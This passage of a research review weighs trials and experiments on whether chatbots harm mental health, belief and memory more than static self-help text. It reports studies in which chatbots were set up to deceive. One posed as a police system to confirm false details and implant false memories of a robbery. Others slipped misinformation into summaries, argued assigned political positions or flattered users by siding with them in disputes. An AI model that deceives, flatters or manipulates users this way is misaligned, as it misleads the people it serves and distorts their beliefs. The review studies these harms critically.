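Every row except the second describes a doubling of risk, but the number of people needed varies enormously because it depends on how common the events are. A trial with 23,500 people in each group would have, on average, about 24 events with the text and 47 with the chatbot, which is just enough to detect the difference reliably.

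The Limbic trial would have had roughly a 70% chance of detecting a doubling of deterioration from 6% to 12%, if it had tested for one. It had almost no chance of detecting a doubling from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, which would take 47,000 people. The six trials in the table of harms enrolled 1,193 people in total, including the students who texted each other, so pooling them would still leave too few people even if they had all recorded the same events.

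If a chatbot seriously harmed 1 in 1,000 users over six weeks, the chance of finding no cases among the 322 users in Limbic's trial would be about 72%, so the absence of cases there does not contradict the alarming case reports.

Even a larger trial could miss a serious harm if it excluded the people most at risk. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's users are prone to delusions, and that it seriously harms 1 in 20 of them and nobody else. That is 1 user in 2,000, or 5,000 people among ten million. A trial that screened out everybody prone to delusions would find no cases, however many people it enrolled. The trial by He and colleagues did screen for hallucinations and delusions. McFadyen and colleagues list no such exclusion, but at the supposed rate only about three of their 322 app users would have been prone to delusions, and most likely none of those three would have been seriously harmed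 in six weeks.

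## Trials that change one feature of a chatbot

A chatbot differs from a workbook in several ways, so a trial that compares the two can't show which difference matters. Other researchers have given a chatbot to all or nearly all participants and varied one feature at a time. These trials don't include a workbook group, so they can't show whether a chatbot is riskier than a workbook, but they can suggest which features deserve the most concern.

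Changing one feature of a chatbot rarely affected how depressed, anxious or lonely people were a few weeks later. It more often affected how attached they became to the chatbot and whether they acted on its advice. The trials that compared chatbots with written self-help mostly did not measure these two outcomes.

### Why a waiting list can't isolate interactivity

Therabot, a generative chatbot built for treatment, did better than a waiting list in a randomised trial. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent*, a paper about a different chatbot, cites effect sizes of 0.63 to 0.90 for depression, generalised anxiety and eating disorders. But besides replies that responded to them, Therabot's users got therapeutic exercises, attention and hope of improvement, at least some of which a workbook could have supplied.

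Comparison with a waiting list can also hide harm. Like a self-guided course, a chatbot that made some people worse could still look protective, because its exercises might help more people than its responsiveness harmed. To detect the extra harm, a trial would need a comparison group doing the same exercises on paper.

Therabot's safety record also reflects human supervision. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when a user seemed at risk or the chatbot had replied badly. Most people who use a general-purpose assistant don't have this supervision.

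Few researchers have recorded harm carefully enough to compare one chatbot with another. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a 2025 review that covers Therabot, found no serious adverse event that researchers had attributed to a chatbot, but many studies didn't report adverse events at all. According to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a 2026 review, none of the studies it covered defined an adverse event and only two reported formal monitoring. McFadyen and colleagues are unusual in this field for asking users of Limbic Care their weekly question.

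### Personal data and memory

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran the largest trial of personalisation in everyday advice (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). It recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the British population, and each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about a hobby.

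For the people with a problem to discuss, the researchers varied three instructions to the model, each of which could be on or off. This is a 2×2×2 design, and it produces eight groups:

- **Safety:** whether the instructions stressed safe practice.
- **Actionability:** whether they asked for specific steps or general advice.
- **Personal information:** whether the model received the person's demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers to 16 questions about the problem.

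Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Using personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. The other two instructions made no reliable difference. The personalised chatbot did not give more advice, so the researchers suspect its suggestions fitted people's lives better.

Giving the chatbot personal information didn't seem to do any harm. People whose chatbot had this information reported slightly better well-being at follow-up than people whose chatbot didn't, but no better than the hobby group. The worry is that a more influential chatbot would also sway people more when it is wrong. More than 60% of people followed advice that another model had rated as high-stakes, so they weren't following only trivial suggestions. All of these results rely on self-reports.

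A filter checked every reply before the user saw it and made the model write another if the reply looked harmful. Without the filter, 22 people (0.96%) would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. Telling the model to put safety first did not make such replies less common. The 0.96% is rough because the professionals whose ratings trained the filter often disagreed about what counted as harmful.

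These numbers give a rough estimate of how much personalisation adds to the danger. If people followed harmful advice as readily as any other advice, about 71 users in 10,000 would act on it without personalisation and 75 with it. The true numbers are probably lower, because people follow only some of the many suggestions in a conversation. A filter that catches most harmful replies would therefore prevent far more harm in this setting than withholding personal information from the chatbot.

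Luettgau and colleagues also looked for people who got worse. They used two-question scales for depression and anxiety, scored from 0 to 6, and counted a rise of two points as reliable deterioration. About 6% to 8% of people got worse in every group, including the hobby group. Roughly 1,000 people had a personalised chatbot and 1,000 did not, which was nearly enough to detect a rise from 6% to 9%. These rates can't be compared with the 5.8% in trials of self-guided internet CBT because the scales are too different from the PHQ-9. Two authors also list an affiliation with Limbic, which makes Limbic Care.

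Memory across conversations is a different kind of personalisation, and closer to what commercial assistants offer. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gave half of about 2,000 people a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations. They talked to it every weekday for four weeks. People noticed the memory, rating how well the chatbot seemed to remember them at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 in the group without it. Memory had no effect on how likeable they found the chatbot or on their emotional or social health, but it made them slightly more inclined to see the chatbot as a friend and to say that AI seems conscious.

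Four weeks of short chats produce much less information than an assistant may store about a regular user. The trial also can't show how memory affects someone with a developing delusion, whose chatbot might bring up last week's suspicions as if they were settled facts.

### Generated replies against scripted ones

If unpredictable text is the main danger, a chatbot that composes its replies should do worse than one that picks from replies its makers wrote. The closest test compared two versions of Woebot, a CBT chatbot, one using a language model and the other following rules. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports on 160 adults who used Woebot for two weeks. Both versions asked about users' moods, helped them challenge negative thoughts and offered a gratitude journal.

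| | Generated replies | Scripted replies |
|---|---|---|
| Users who completed the trial's random assignment | 81 | 79 |
| Problems the chatbot described correctly, according to the user | 98% | 69% |
| Bond with the chatbot after two weeks (out of 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Exchanges of messages | 267 | 342 |
| Serious adverse events | 0 | 0 |

The generative version was much better at putting people's problems into words, but people did not bond with it more strongly. This is some evidence against the theory that people trust a chatbot because it seems to understand them, but the trial was too small to test for differences in bond or any other outcome. The theory may also still hold for longer use or freer conversation.

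The researchers read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke their rules, which banned diagnoses, medical advice, offensive language and answers to off-topic questions. But such a check can miss unsuitable replies. When one user said only that they felt hungover, the chatbot replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". A clinician writing a script would be unlikely to offer that reply to someone who might have a drinking problem.

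This trial is good evidence that a company can keep a language model under tight control for two weeks, but we can learn little about ChatGPT from it. Software screened every message from the user and every reply from the model, an early one called text-davinci-003. The trial excluded anyone who had a plan to end their life or had attempted suicide in the past year. The company that makes Woebot ran the trial and employed all the paper's authors.

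Several meta-analyses include more trials, but their evidence is less direct. They compare the average benefit in trials of rule-based chatbots with the average in trials of generative ones. Nobody assigned people to one kind or the other, so the two sets of trials may also differ in their participants, length and comparison groups.

Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) pooled 15 studies in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*. For depression, rule-based chatbots had an effect of 0.27 and generative ones 0.41. Only three of the generative studies measured depression, so the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.57 in favour of rule-based chatbots to 0.75 in favour of generative ones. The researchers also found no significant difference between rule-based chatbots and self-help books, again with a very wide margin of error.

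More recent reviews haven't settled the question. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 trials, and *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten.

| Review | Trials or studies | Rule-based against generative |
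|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 15, six of them generative | 0.27 against 0.41 for depression, not a significant difference |
| Gong and colleagues | 29 | No significant difference (p = 0.64) |
| Yuan and colleagues | 10, two of them generative | 0.25 against 0.27, no difference |

Reviewers also disagree about which chatbots count as generative rather than scripted. Yuan and colleagues count two as generative, but one of them is XiaoE, whose content came from psychologists, so their category includes a system quite unlike ChatGPT. Gong and colleagues recommend that developers move from rigid scripts to language models, though they found no sign in their own comparison that this would relieve symptoms faster. They base the recommendation more on users' complaints that scripted chatbots repeat themselves.

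Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, cite an earlier meta-analysis in which generative chatbots relieved depression more than scripted ones. Their own analysis of 14 trials of generative chatbots finds an average effect of 0.30, but they estimate that the true effect in a new setting could be anywhere from −0.85 to 1.67, from serious harm to great benefit. Chatbots built mainly for company or emotional support did better than those built around tasks, but this too is a comparison between trials. The analysis also excluded any trial that gave its comparison group a chatbot, and such trials are the best suited to isolating the effect of one feature.

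These reviews provide less evidence than their number suggests. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a 2026 review of reviews, found that many of them pooled the same trials but still reached different conclusions about whether chatbots help with anxiety. The reviews' main results are also average symptom scores, which may not show rare harm.

### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

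We can learn little about general-purpose assistants from trials of treatment chatbots unless the trials compare the two. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) compared them in a three-week trial with 147 adults. One group used ChatMind, a generative app based on solution-focused therapy, which steers each conversation towards a small step the person could take. Another was told to use ordinary ChatGPT as if it were a therapy chatbot and talk about whatever was bothering them. A third group only filled in questionnaires.

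PHQ-9 scores fell 2.7 points more with ChatMind, and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT, than in that third group. The difference between the chatbots was 0.2 points (95% confidence interval from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 in ChatGPT's). Neither chatbot significantly improved anxiety or general well-being. People were more likely to finish their nine sessions with ChatGPT (62%) than with ChatMind (39%), perhaps because ChatMind required a promotional code and its sessions were more rigid.

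A therapeutic design therefore added no clear benefit for these people, but the trial is only weak evidence that it adds no safety. Kuta writes that no adverse events were reported, but doesn't describe regularly asking participants about them. ChatMind detected language about self-harm and referred users to a helpline, while the ChatGPT group had only whatever protections OpenAI had built in. The groups had 44 and 60 people, none of them in psychiatric treatment, so the trial probably would not have revealed a difference in how the two chatbots handled a crisis. Many people also dropped out, and the paper's table and text give different numbers for this.

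### How hard a chatbot tries to be a friend

The strongest evidence that one feature of a chatbot changes people comes from the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. They varied the chatbot's memory and how strongly it sought a relationship with its user. A relationship-seeking chatbot shows personality and humour, simulates emotion, claims to have its own experiences and signals that it cares about the user. The least relationship-seeking version is formal and distant.

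The researchers could have asked for this behaviour in the model's instructions, but users can often talk a model out of its instructions. They altered the model's internal workings instead. As a language model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a direction in these numbers, called a steering vector, that makes replies more relationship-seeking. They then added a multiple of it at one point in the model:

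new numbers = old numbers + λ × steering vector

At λ = 0, the model, Llama-3.1-70B, behaves as its makers intended. Positive values of λ make it warmer and negative values make it colder. Participants talked to the model with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones.

| Outcome after relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding AI | Difference |
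|---|---|
| Sees the AI as more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 points out of 100 |
| Feels that the AI understands them | +10.3 points |
| Feels sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 points |
| Intends to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Relies on the AI between sessions | +2.7 points |
| Finds the AI helpful | No significant difference |
| Emotional health after four weeks | No difference (0.00 standard deviations) |
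| Social health after four weeks | No significant difference (0.04 standard deviations) |

The estimated effect on emotional health is precise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. An effect of 0.05 would be about a quarter of a point on the PHQ-9. The chatbot's manner changed how people felt about the AI and what they wanted from it, but measuring only symptoms would have missed these changes.

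The warm chatbots also lost some of their appeal over time. In the first session, people found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging. Developers who ask users to compare replies after a single conversation will therefore overestimate how much people will like a friendly model after a month.

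Addiction research distinguishes between liking something and wanting it. Kirk and colleagues used this distinction to sort participants by whether their enjoyment of the chatbot (liking) and their sadness at parting from it (wanting) rose or fell over the month. In 23% of people, sadness grew while enjoyment declined, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking chatbot rather than a relationship-avoiding one.

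"Dependency" is a strong word for that pattern. It comes from a few ratings on a sliding scale, and people could show it without neglecting their work or friends. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and feeling a little sad that a month-long study is ending isn't a disorder. People's behaviour did match their ratings to some extent. The 44% who accepted an offer of extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot had reported much more sadness at parting than those who declined.

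Most effects peaked at λ = 0.5 rather than at the warmest setting, which people found less appealing. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, newer models were more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model matched λ = 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already moving towards the setting that produced the most attachment. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

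Even this trial changed more than one feature. In tests of the steered model, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than participants encountered. The warmer chatbot was therefore also more agreeable, so the trial can't show whether people felt understood because it was friendly or because it took their side. The difference matters for the belief feedback loop because warmth can't confirm a false belief without agreement. None of the trials in this section varied agreement on its own.

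### What people talk about

Three trials randomly assigned the topic of conversation, which isn't a software feature but changed the results about as much as any feature did. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who had just discussed a problem scored lower on well-being than people who had just discussed a hobby. The gap was small, at 0.09 on a standardised score, and had disappeared two to three weeks later. The researchers describe the conversations as giving a temporary boost, so discussing a problem may have raised well-being less than discussing a hobby did, rather than lowered it.

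Kirk and colleagues found a longer-lasting gap when they asked half their participants to discuss emotional and personal topics with a chatbot and the other half to debate British policy with one. After four weeks, the first group had slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, or about a third of a PHQ-9 point. They also relied on the chatbot more, and this difference grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the last. Discussing emotional topics with a relationship-seeking chatbot produced one extra case of the dependency pattern for every 11 people, compared with discussing politics with a cold one.

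In a companion study, another 1,506 people from the same pool had only one conversation and returned about a month later. People who had debated policy for a month ended up with better emotional health than those who had done so once, while people who had discussed their feelings for a month ended up about the same as those who had done so once. The emotional conversations therefore seem to have failed to help rather than done harm, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

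The obvious explanation is that going over one's troubles every day can keep them in mind, as it seemed to for the students who ruminated in Haeffel's workbook trial. This explanation doesn't involve interactivity, and a paper diary of worries might have the same effect. No trial has compared emotional chatbot conversations with emotional writing over a similar period, so it is unclear whether a chatbot makes the effect worse or more bearable.

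### Voice

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, tested whether a human-sounding voice makes a chatbot more addictive. The 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned a type of conversation: personal, non-personal or anything the person liked.

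Voice increased use from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. But among people who used the chatbot for the same length of time, those with either voice were less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot at the end than those with text. The differences were tiny, about 0.03 or 0.04 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4 and 0.07 to 0.11 on a dependence scale from 1 to 5.

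Holding use constant partly undoes the random assignment, because voice affected how long people used the chatbot. A text user who spent six minutes a day on it was keener than most of the text group, whereas six minutes was about average for people given the engaging voice. If keener users tend to be lonelier, comparing people with equal minutes will make text users look lonelier even if voice has no effect on loneliness. Comparing everyone in each group, regardless of use, would avoid this problem.

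Differences in the conversations are another possible explanation. The text chatbot expressed empathy more often than either voice chatbot, and people told it more about themselves. People can form an attachment through typing, and the trial gives little evidence that a voice is dangerous in itself. The two voice chatbots also had different instructions about what to say, so the trial didn't separate the effect of sound from the effect of content.

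People assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, again with use held constant, but less dependent on the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional topics increased reliance, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two studies used different comparison groups. Kirk and colleagues compared emotional topics with policy debates, which few people need a chatbot for, whereas people who choose their own topics can use a chatbot for whatever they find most useful.

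### Heavy use

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, depended more on the chatbot and showed more signs of compulsive use. This is the trial's most quoted finding, but the researchers did not randomly assign how much people used the chatbot. They asked for at least five minutes a day, and participants chose how much more to use it. Some averaged about a minute a day, and one averaged nearly 28.

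Heavy use might cause loneliness or result from it. Fang and colleagues accounted for how lonely each person was at the start, which solves part of this problem, but not for changes during the month. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week will probably be lonelier by the fourth, and may talk to ChatGPT more because of it. Such cases would produce the same correlation between heavy use and loneliness even if the chatbot had no effect or helped.

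The trial also cannot show how using a chatbot affected people on average, because every participant had one. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across all the groups over the four weeks, but either change could be due to the season or to taking part in a study.

Kirk and colleagues come closer to testing dose, because they set the number of sessions in advance. People who had talked to the chatbot for a month were about twice as likely to say goodbye to it as people who had talked to it once, and were more interested in AI companionship. Relationship-seeking had no effect on that interest after a single conversation, but had a clear effect after a month. This second result is better evidence that repeated use matters, because the comparison of warm and cold chatbots within each study was randomised, while the comparison of one conversation with a month was not.

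To test heavy use properly, researchers would need to assign people at random to different amounts of use, such as 10 minutes or two hours a day. They would have ethical doubts about the two-hour group, but they could recruit people who already talk to a chatbot that much and ask half of them to cut down. None of these trials did so. Participants in the two trials that lasted a month typically spent two to four hours with the chatbot in total, so even the randomised results apply to light use.

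## Laboratory experiments on belief, memory and judgement

Researchers could hardly assign depressed patients to a chatbot instructed to mislead or flatter them, but laboratory experiments can test such chatbots by using safer material, such as an opinion on immigration, a video of a robbery or an old quarrel with a friend. These experiments usually involve ordinary adults and a single session. They can compare a conversation directly with a fixed text. They can also vary how much a reply agrees with the user, which none of the trials of single features did in isolation.

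### Conversation against a single message

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments on persuasion, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They instructed each model to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

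Some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead of talking to it. A message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more than the message did. For GPT-4.5, a larger model, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 points more. The paper gives these gains as 41% and 52%, although the first works out to 48%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

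Personalisation added little to the models' persuasiveness. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on data that also covered age, gender and politics. On average this raised the effect by 0.43 points, from a base of 8.5, and no method added more than a point. In the British advice trial by Luettgau and colleagues, personal information also made only a modest difference to how many people followed a chatbot's suggestions. So personalisation is probably not the main reason conversation is more persuasive than a short message.

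Two smaller projects found no such advantage for conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view in one of four ways: a generic message, a message tailored to the person, a six-turn debate, or a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change. The researchers expected the two conversations to work best, but all four approaches moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and neither conversation nor tailoring had a clear advantage.

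Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, matched the content more closely. Walter tried to move Americans with a firm view on immigration towards the middle of a seven-point scale. One group read a list of arguments, and another talked to GPT-4o, which had the same list. A third talked to a human persuader, who also had the list and could earn a $1 bonus for changing the other person's mind. All three methods reduced polarisation by about 10 percentage points, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

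| Experiment | Fixed text | Conversation | Content | Advantage of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 200-word message | 7 turns and 9 minutes on average | Not matched | 2.9 and 3.6 points |
| Argyle and colleagues | One message | 6 turns | Arguments of similar quality | No clear advantage |
| Walter | List of arguments | Up to 6 minutes | Same list of arguments | No significant difference |

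### Why the experiments disagree

The studies may disagree less than they appear to. Argyle and colleagues designed their experiments to detect differences of 2 points or more. If a single message moves opinions by 2.5 to 4 points and a conversation is 50% more persuasive, the conversation adds only 1.3 to 2 points. Their experiments could easily have missed an advantage proportionally as large as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. Walter's comparison could also have missed a moderate difference, because the text and chatbot groups each had fewer than 300 people.

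The amount of information probably matters as well. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations and found that models were more persuasive when they made more claims. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than any other strategy. Deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories, did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

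A nine-minute conversation can fit more claims than a 200-word message, but this may explain only part of the 2.9-point gap in persuasion. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, and an average conversation contained 5.6 claims. Even if the short message had contained none, 5.6 claims would account for only 1.7 points. This estimate is rough because GPT-4o may have made more claims than average, and the 0.30 figure is a correlation across different prompts. The rest of the gap could come from the AI answering people's objections or holding their attention for longer.

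In a later experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026), skilled human persuaders lost to AI even though they had chosen their issues, researched them, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000. After coaching, they matched an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length. This supports the idea that much of the AI's persuasive power comes from supplying a lot of information quickly. But both sides were holding conversations, so the result doesn't show how either would compare with a leaflet.

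The choice of control affects how large these effects look, but it does not explain why conversation had a larger effect than text in one project and not in the others. Walter's comparison of text and chatbot had no untreated group. It also excluded anyone who started in the middle of the scale, so some participants would have drifted towards the middle on a second rating anyway. That drift should have been similar in every group, so the comparison between text and chatbot is fairer than the 10-percentage-point figure.

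An earlier experiment in the same paper compared a persuasive chatbot with a "neutral" one on American support for Ukraine. Polarisation was about 20 percentage points lower with the persuasive chatbot. But the neutral chatbot had instructions to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinions, so it may have pushed them away from the middle. If it did, the 20-point difference reflects both the persuasive chatbot's arguments and the neutral chatbot's flattery.

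There is little evidence that conversation persuades people more than fixed text containing the same arguments. A chatbot with no length limit does persuade people more than a short message. A self-help book is much longer than 200 words, so its readers don't lack information as readers of the short message did. But they have to keep reading, and the workbook users in the Limbic trial averaged only 16 minutes in six weeks.

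In all these experiments, the researchers also chose the position the chatbot argued for. Someone talking to an ordinary assistant usually sets the direction of the conversation, and may steer it towards what they already believe. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, cite an experiment in which searching by conversation with a language model increased people's exposure to information that fitted their views, and polarised their opinions. That experiment is closer to the belief feedback loop than arguing about immigration with a chatbot that was assigned a side.

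### False memories of a robbery

A conversation can also change what people think they saw. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery, lasting two and a half minutes. After a short game of Pac-Man, the participants went into one of four groups of 50:

- The control group answered no questions before the memory test.
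- The survey group answered 25 yes-or-no questions on a form. Five contained a false detail, such as a question about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", when the robbers had come on foot.
- The scripted group got the same questions one at a time from a supposed police chatbot, which did not comment on their answers.
- The generative group got the same questions from a chatbot running on GPT-4, which responded to each answer.

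The generative chatbot had instructions to endorse the false details. If someone said yes to the question about the car, it told them they were correct, repeated that the robbers had arrived by car and praised their attention to detail. When one participant was unsure about a robber's tattoo, which didn't exist, it replied that their answer did not match the records and that few people had noticed the tattoo. In the memory test, that participant reported having seen it.

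The table gives the share of the five false details that people in each group remembered as real.

| | Same session | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The comparison between the survey and the scripted chatbot is the most useful for judging whether a chat format does harm. People answered the same misleading questions in both, and putting the questions in a chat window made no clear difference to false memories (p = 0.59). The generative chatbot led to significantly more false memories than either, so the extra ones came from something in its responses.

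The experiment can't show which part of those responses was responsible. The generative chatbot confirmed false answers, added details and repeated the false information, so people in that group encountered it more often. Chan and colleagues had no group that read the same confirmations on paper. A yoked control, in which each person reads another witness's conversation, would show whether people needed their own answers confirmed or only needed to see the false detail several times. Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist who has studied false memories for decades and worked on the experiment, emphasises feedback, saying in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality* that telling people how they did is bound to affect them.

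The effect also shrank after a week. The generative group remembered more than three times as many false details as the control group at first, but less than twice as many a week later, because the control group's count had nearly doubled while the generative group's had barely changed. One likely reason for the control group's increase is that the first memory test mentioned the false details, which exposed the group to them. But people in the generative group were still more confident in their false memories than people in the control or scripted groups.

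This chatbot was much more deceptive than an ordinary assistant that tends to agree. It posed as the police, claimed to have evidence and contradicted people who were right. The experiment shows how much damage a responsive system can do if somebody sets it up to mislead, but not how often an assistant would cause false memories by accident.

### What followed the witness experiment

The same laboratory then compared a misleading conversation with a misleading fixed text. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article on a Thai election, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Some then read a summary of it by GPT-4o, others discussed it with GPT-4o, and a control group did neither. In both the summaries and the discussions, the AI either gave honest information or slipped in false points.

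In *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026), people who had talked to a misleading chatbot remembered the most false points and the fewest true ones. Those who had read a misleading summary remembered slightly more false points than the control group, but the difference could have been due to chance. Each group had only 36 people, and the memory test took place in the same session.

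This is the most direct evidence that false information does more harm in conversation than in static text. Unlike the witnesses, however, people who had talked to the misleading chatbot became less confident in their memories, so it may have confused them as much as it convinced them.

A chatbot can also improve memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025), 90 adults witnessed a mock event. Ten minutes later, the chatbot asked a third of them standard police questions, a person asked another third the same questions, and the rest were not questioned. A week later, everyone had a full interview with a person.

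| In the full interview | ChatCharlie | Person | No early questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct details recalled | 56.7 | 52.5 | 38.2 |
| Share of recalled details that were correct | 88.9% | 89.9% | 85.2% |

ChatCharlie asked open, standard questions and stored the answers without judging them. Recalling an event soon afterwards helps fix it in memory, and a paper form might do this as well, since British police already have one for witnesses. The ChatCharlie and scripted chatbot results suggest that questioning by a machine doesn't harm memory as long as the machine doesn't suggest answers or confirm wrong ones.

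Zhou and colleagues had 28 people watch a 36-second video of a robbery and write a witness statement with GPT's help. Half used standard GPT, and half a version that followed a police interview protocol. With standard GPT, people who felt they had understood the event clearly were more likely to trust its output. With the guided version, how clearly people felt they remembered the event better matched what they actually recalled. Because the study was so small and had no group working without AI, it is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than as evidence of harm.

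Fixed media can distort memory too. The MIT Media Lab describes an experiment, involving no conversation, in which people first saw real images and later AI-edited versions. Those who saw AI-generated videos of the edited images had about twice as many false recollections as the control group.

None of this shows that chatbots can give people false memories of their own lives. People can easily accept a wrong detail about a stranger's robbery because it matters little to them. In a well-known series of studies, psychologists tried to convince adults that they had got lost in a shopping mall as children. Chan and colleagues cite a 2023 repeat in which 35% of participants reported such a memory. But Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought* describes a reanalysis of the same data which found that nobody had formed a complete false memory. Many had recalled real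 events or doubted the invented details.

This matters for therapy because Lilienfeld lists techniques for recovering buried memories as probably harmful. A chatbot that asked leading questions about childhood abuse and then confirmed the answers would repeat the worst feature of those techniques. We can't estimate from an experiment with a robbery video how many people would come to believe a false suggestion of abuse.

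### Flattery and quarrels

People often bring quarrels to a chatbot, and a chatbot that agrees with them can do harm even if all its factual statements are true. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how often 11 leading models side with the user. They used 11,587 messages, including requests for advice and descriptions of lying, forgery and other harmful acts. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

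One set of messages came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. Reddit users are not authoritative judges, but the researchers got similar results with other human judges.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test the effects of this agreement. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a single reply that either endorsed their behaviour or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic version took the user's side about as often as commercial models do. Everyone then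 rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

| Effect of a sycophantic reply, compared with a critical one | First written experiment | Second written experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.53 points (43%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
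| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 points (28%) | −1.03 points (21%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received the critical response, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic one. This may be partly because the sycophantic responses were less likely to mention the other person or address their point of view.

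### Whether the harm needs a conversation

Interactivity does not make conversational AI riskier than static self-help text. In the written experiments, agreeable text was enough to make participants more convinced that they were right, even though they couldn't respond, ask for more or steer the reply.

The effects were larger with written replies than in live chat, but that doesn't mean conversation protects people. The written experiments used imaginary disputes that other people had already judged, and participants had no history with anybody involved. In the live chat, participants discussed something that had happened to them, possibly years before, and they had probably already made up their minds about it. Some may have been in the right. Any of these differences could explain the smaller effect. To isolate the effect of interaction, researchers would have to recruit people with real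 conflicts and give half of them a single agreeable letter and the other half an agreeable chat.

The experiments also lacked a neutral group. They compared endorsement with criticism, so part of each difference may come from the critical reply making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues found neutral replies hard to write because participants often took them as agreement. Having an assistant stay out of an argument may therefore not make it safe. A user who describes a row with a sister and gets practical suggestions, with no comment on who was right, may conclude that the assistant is on their side.

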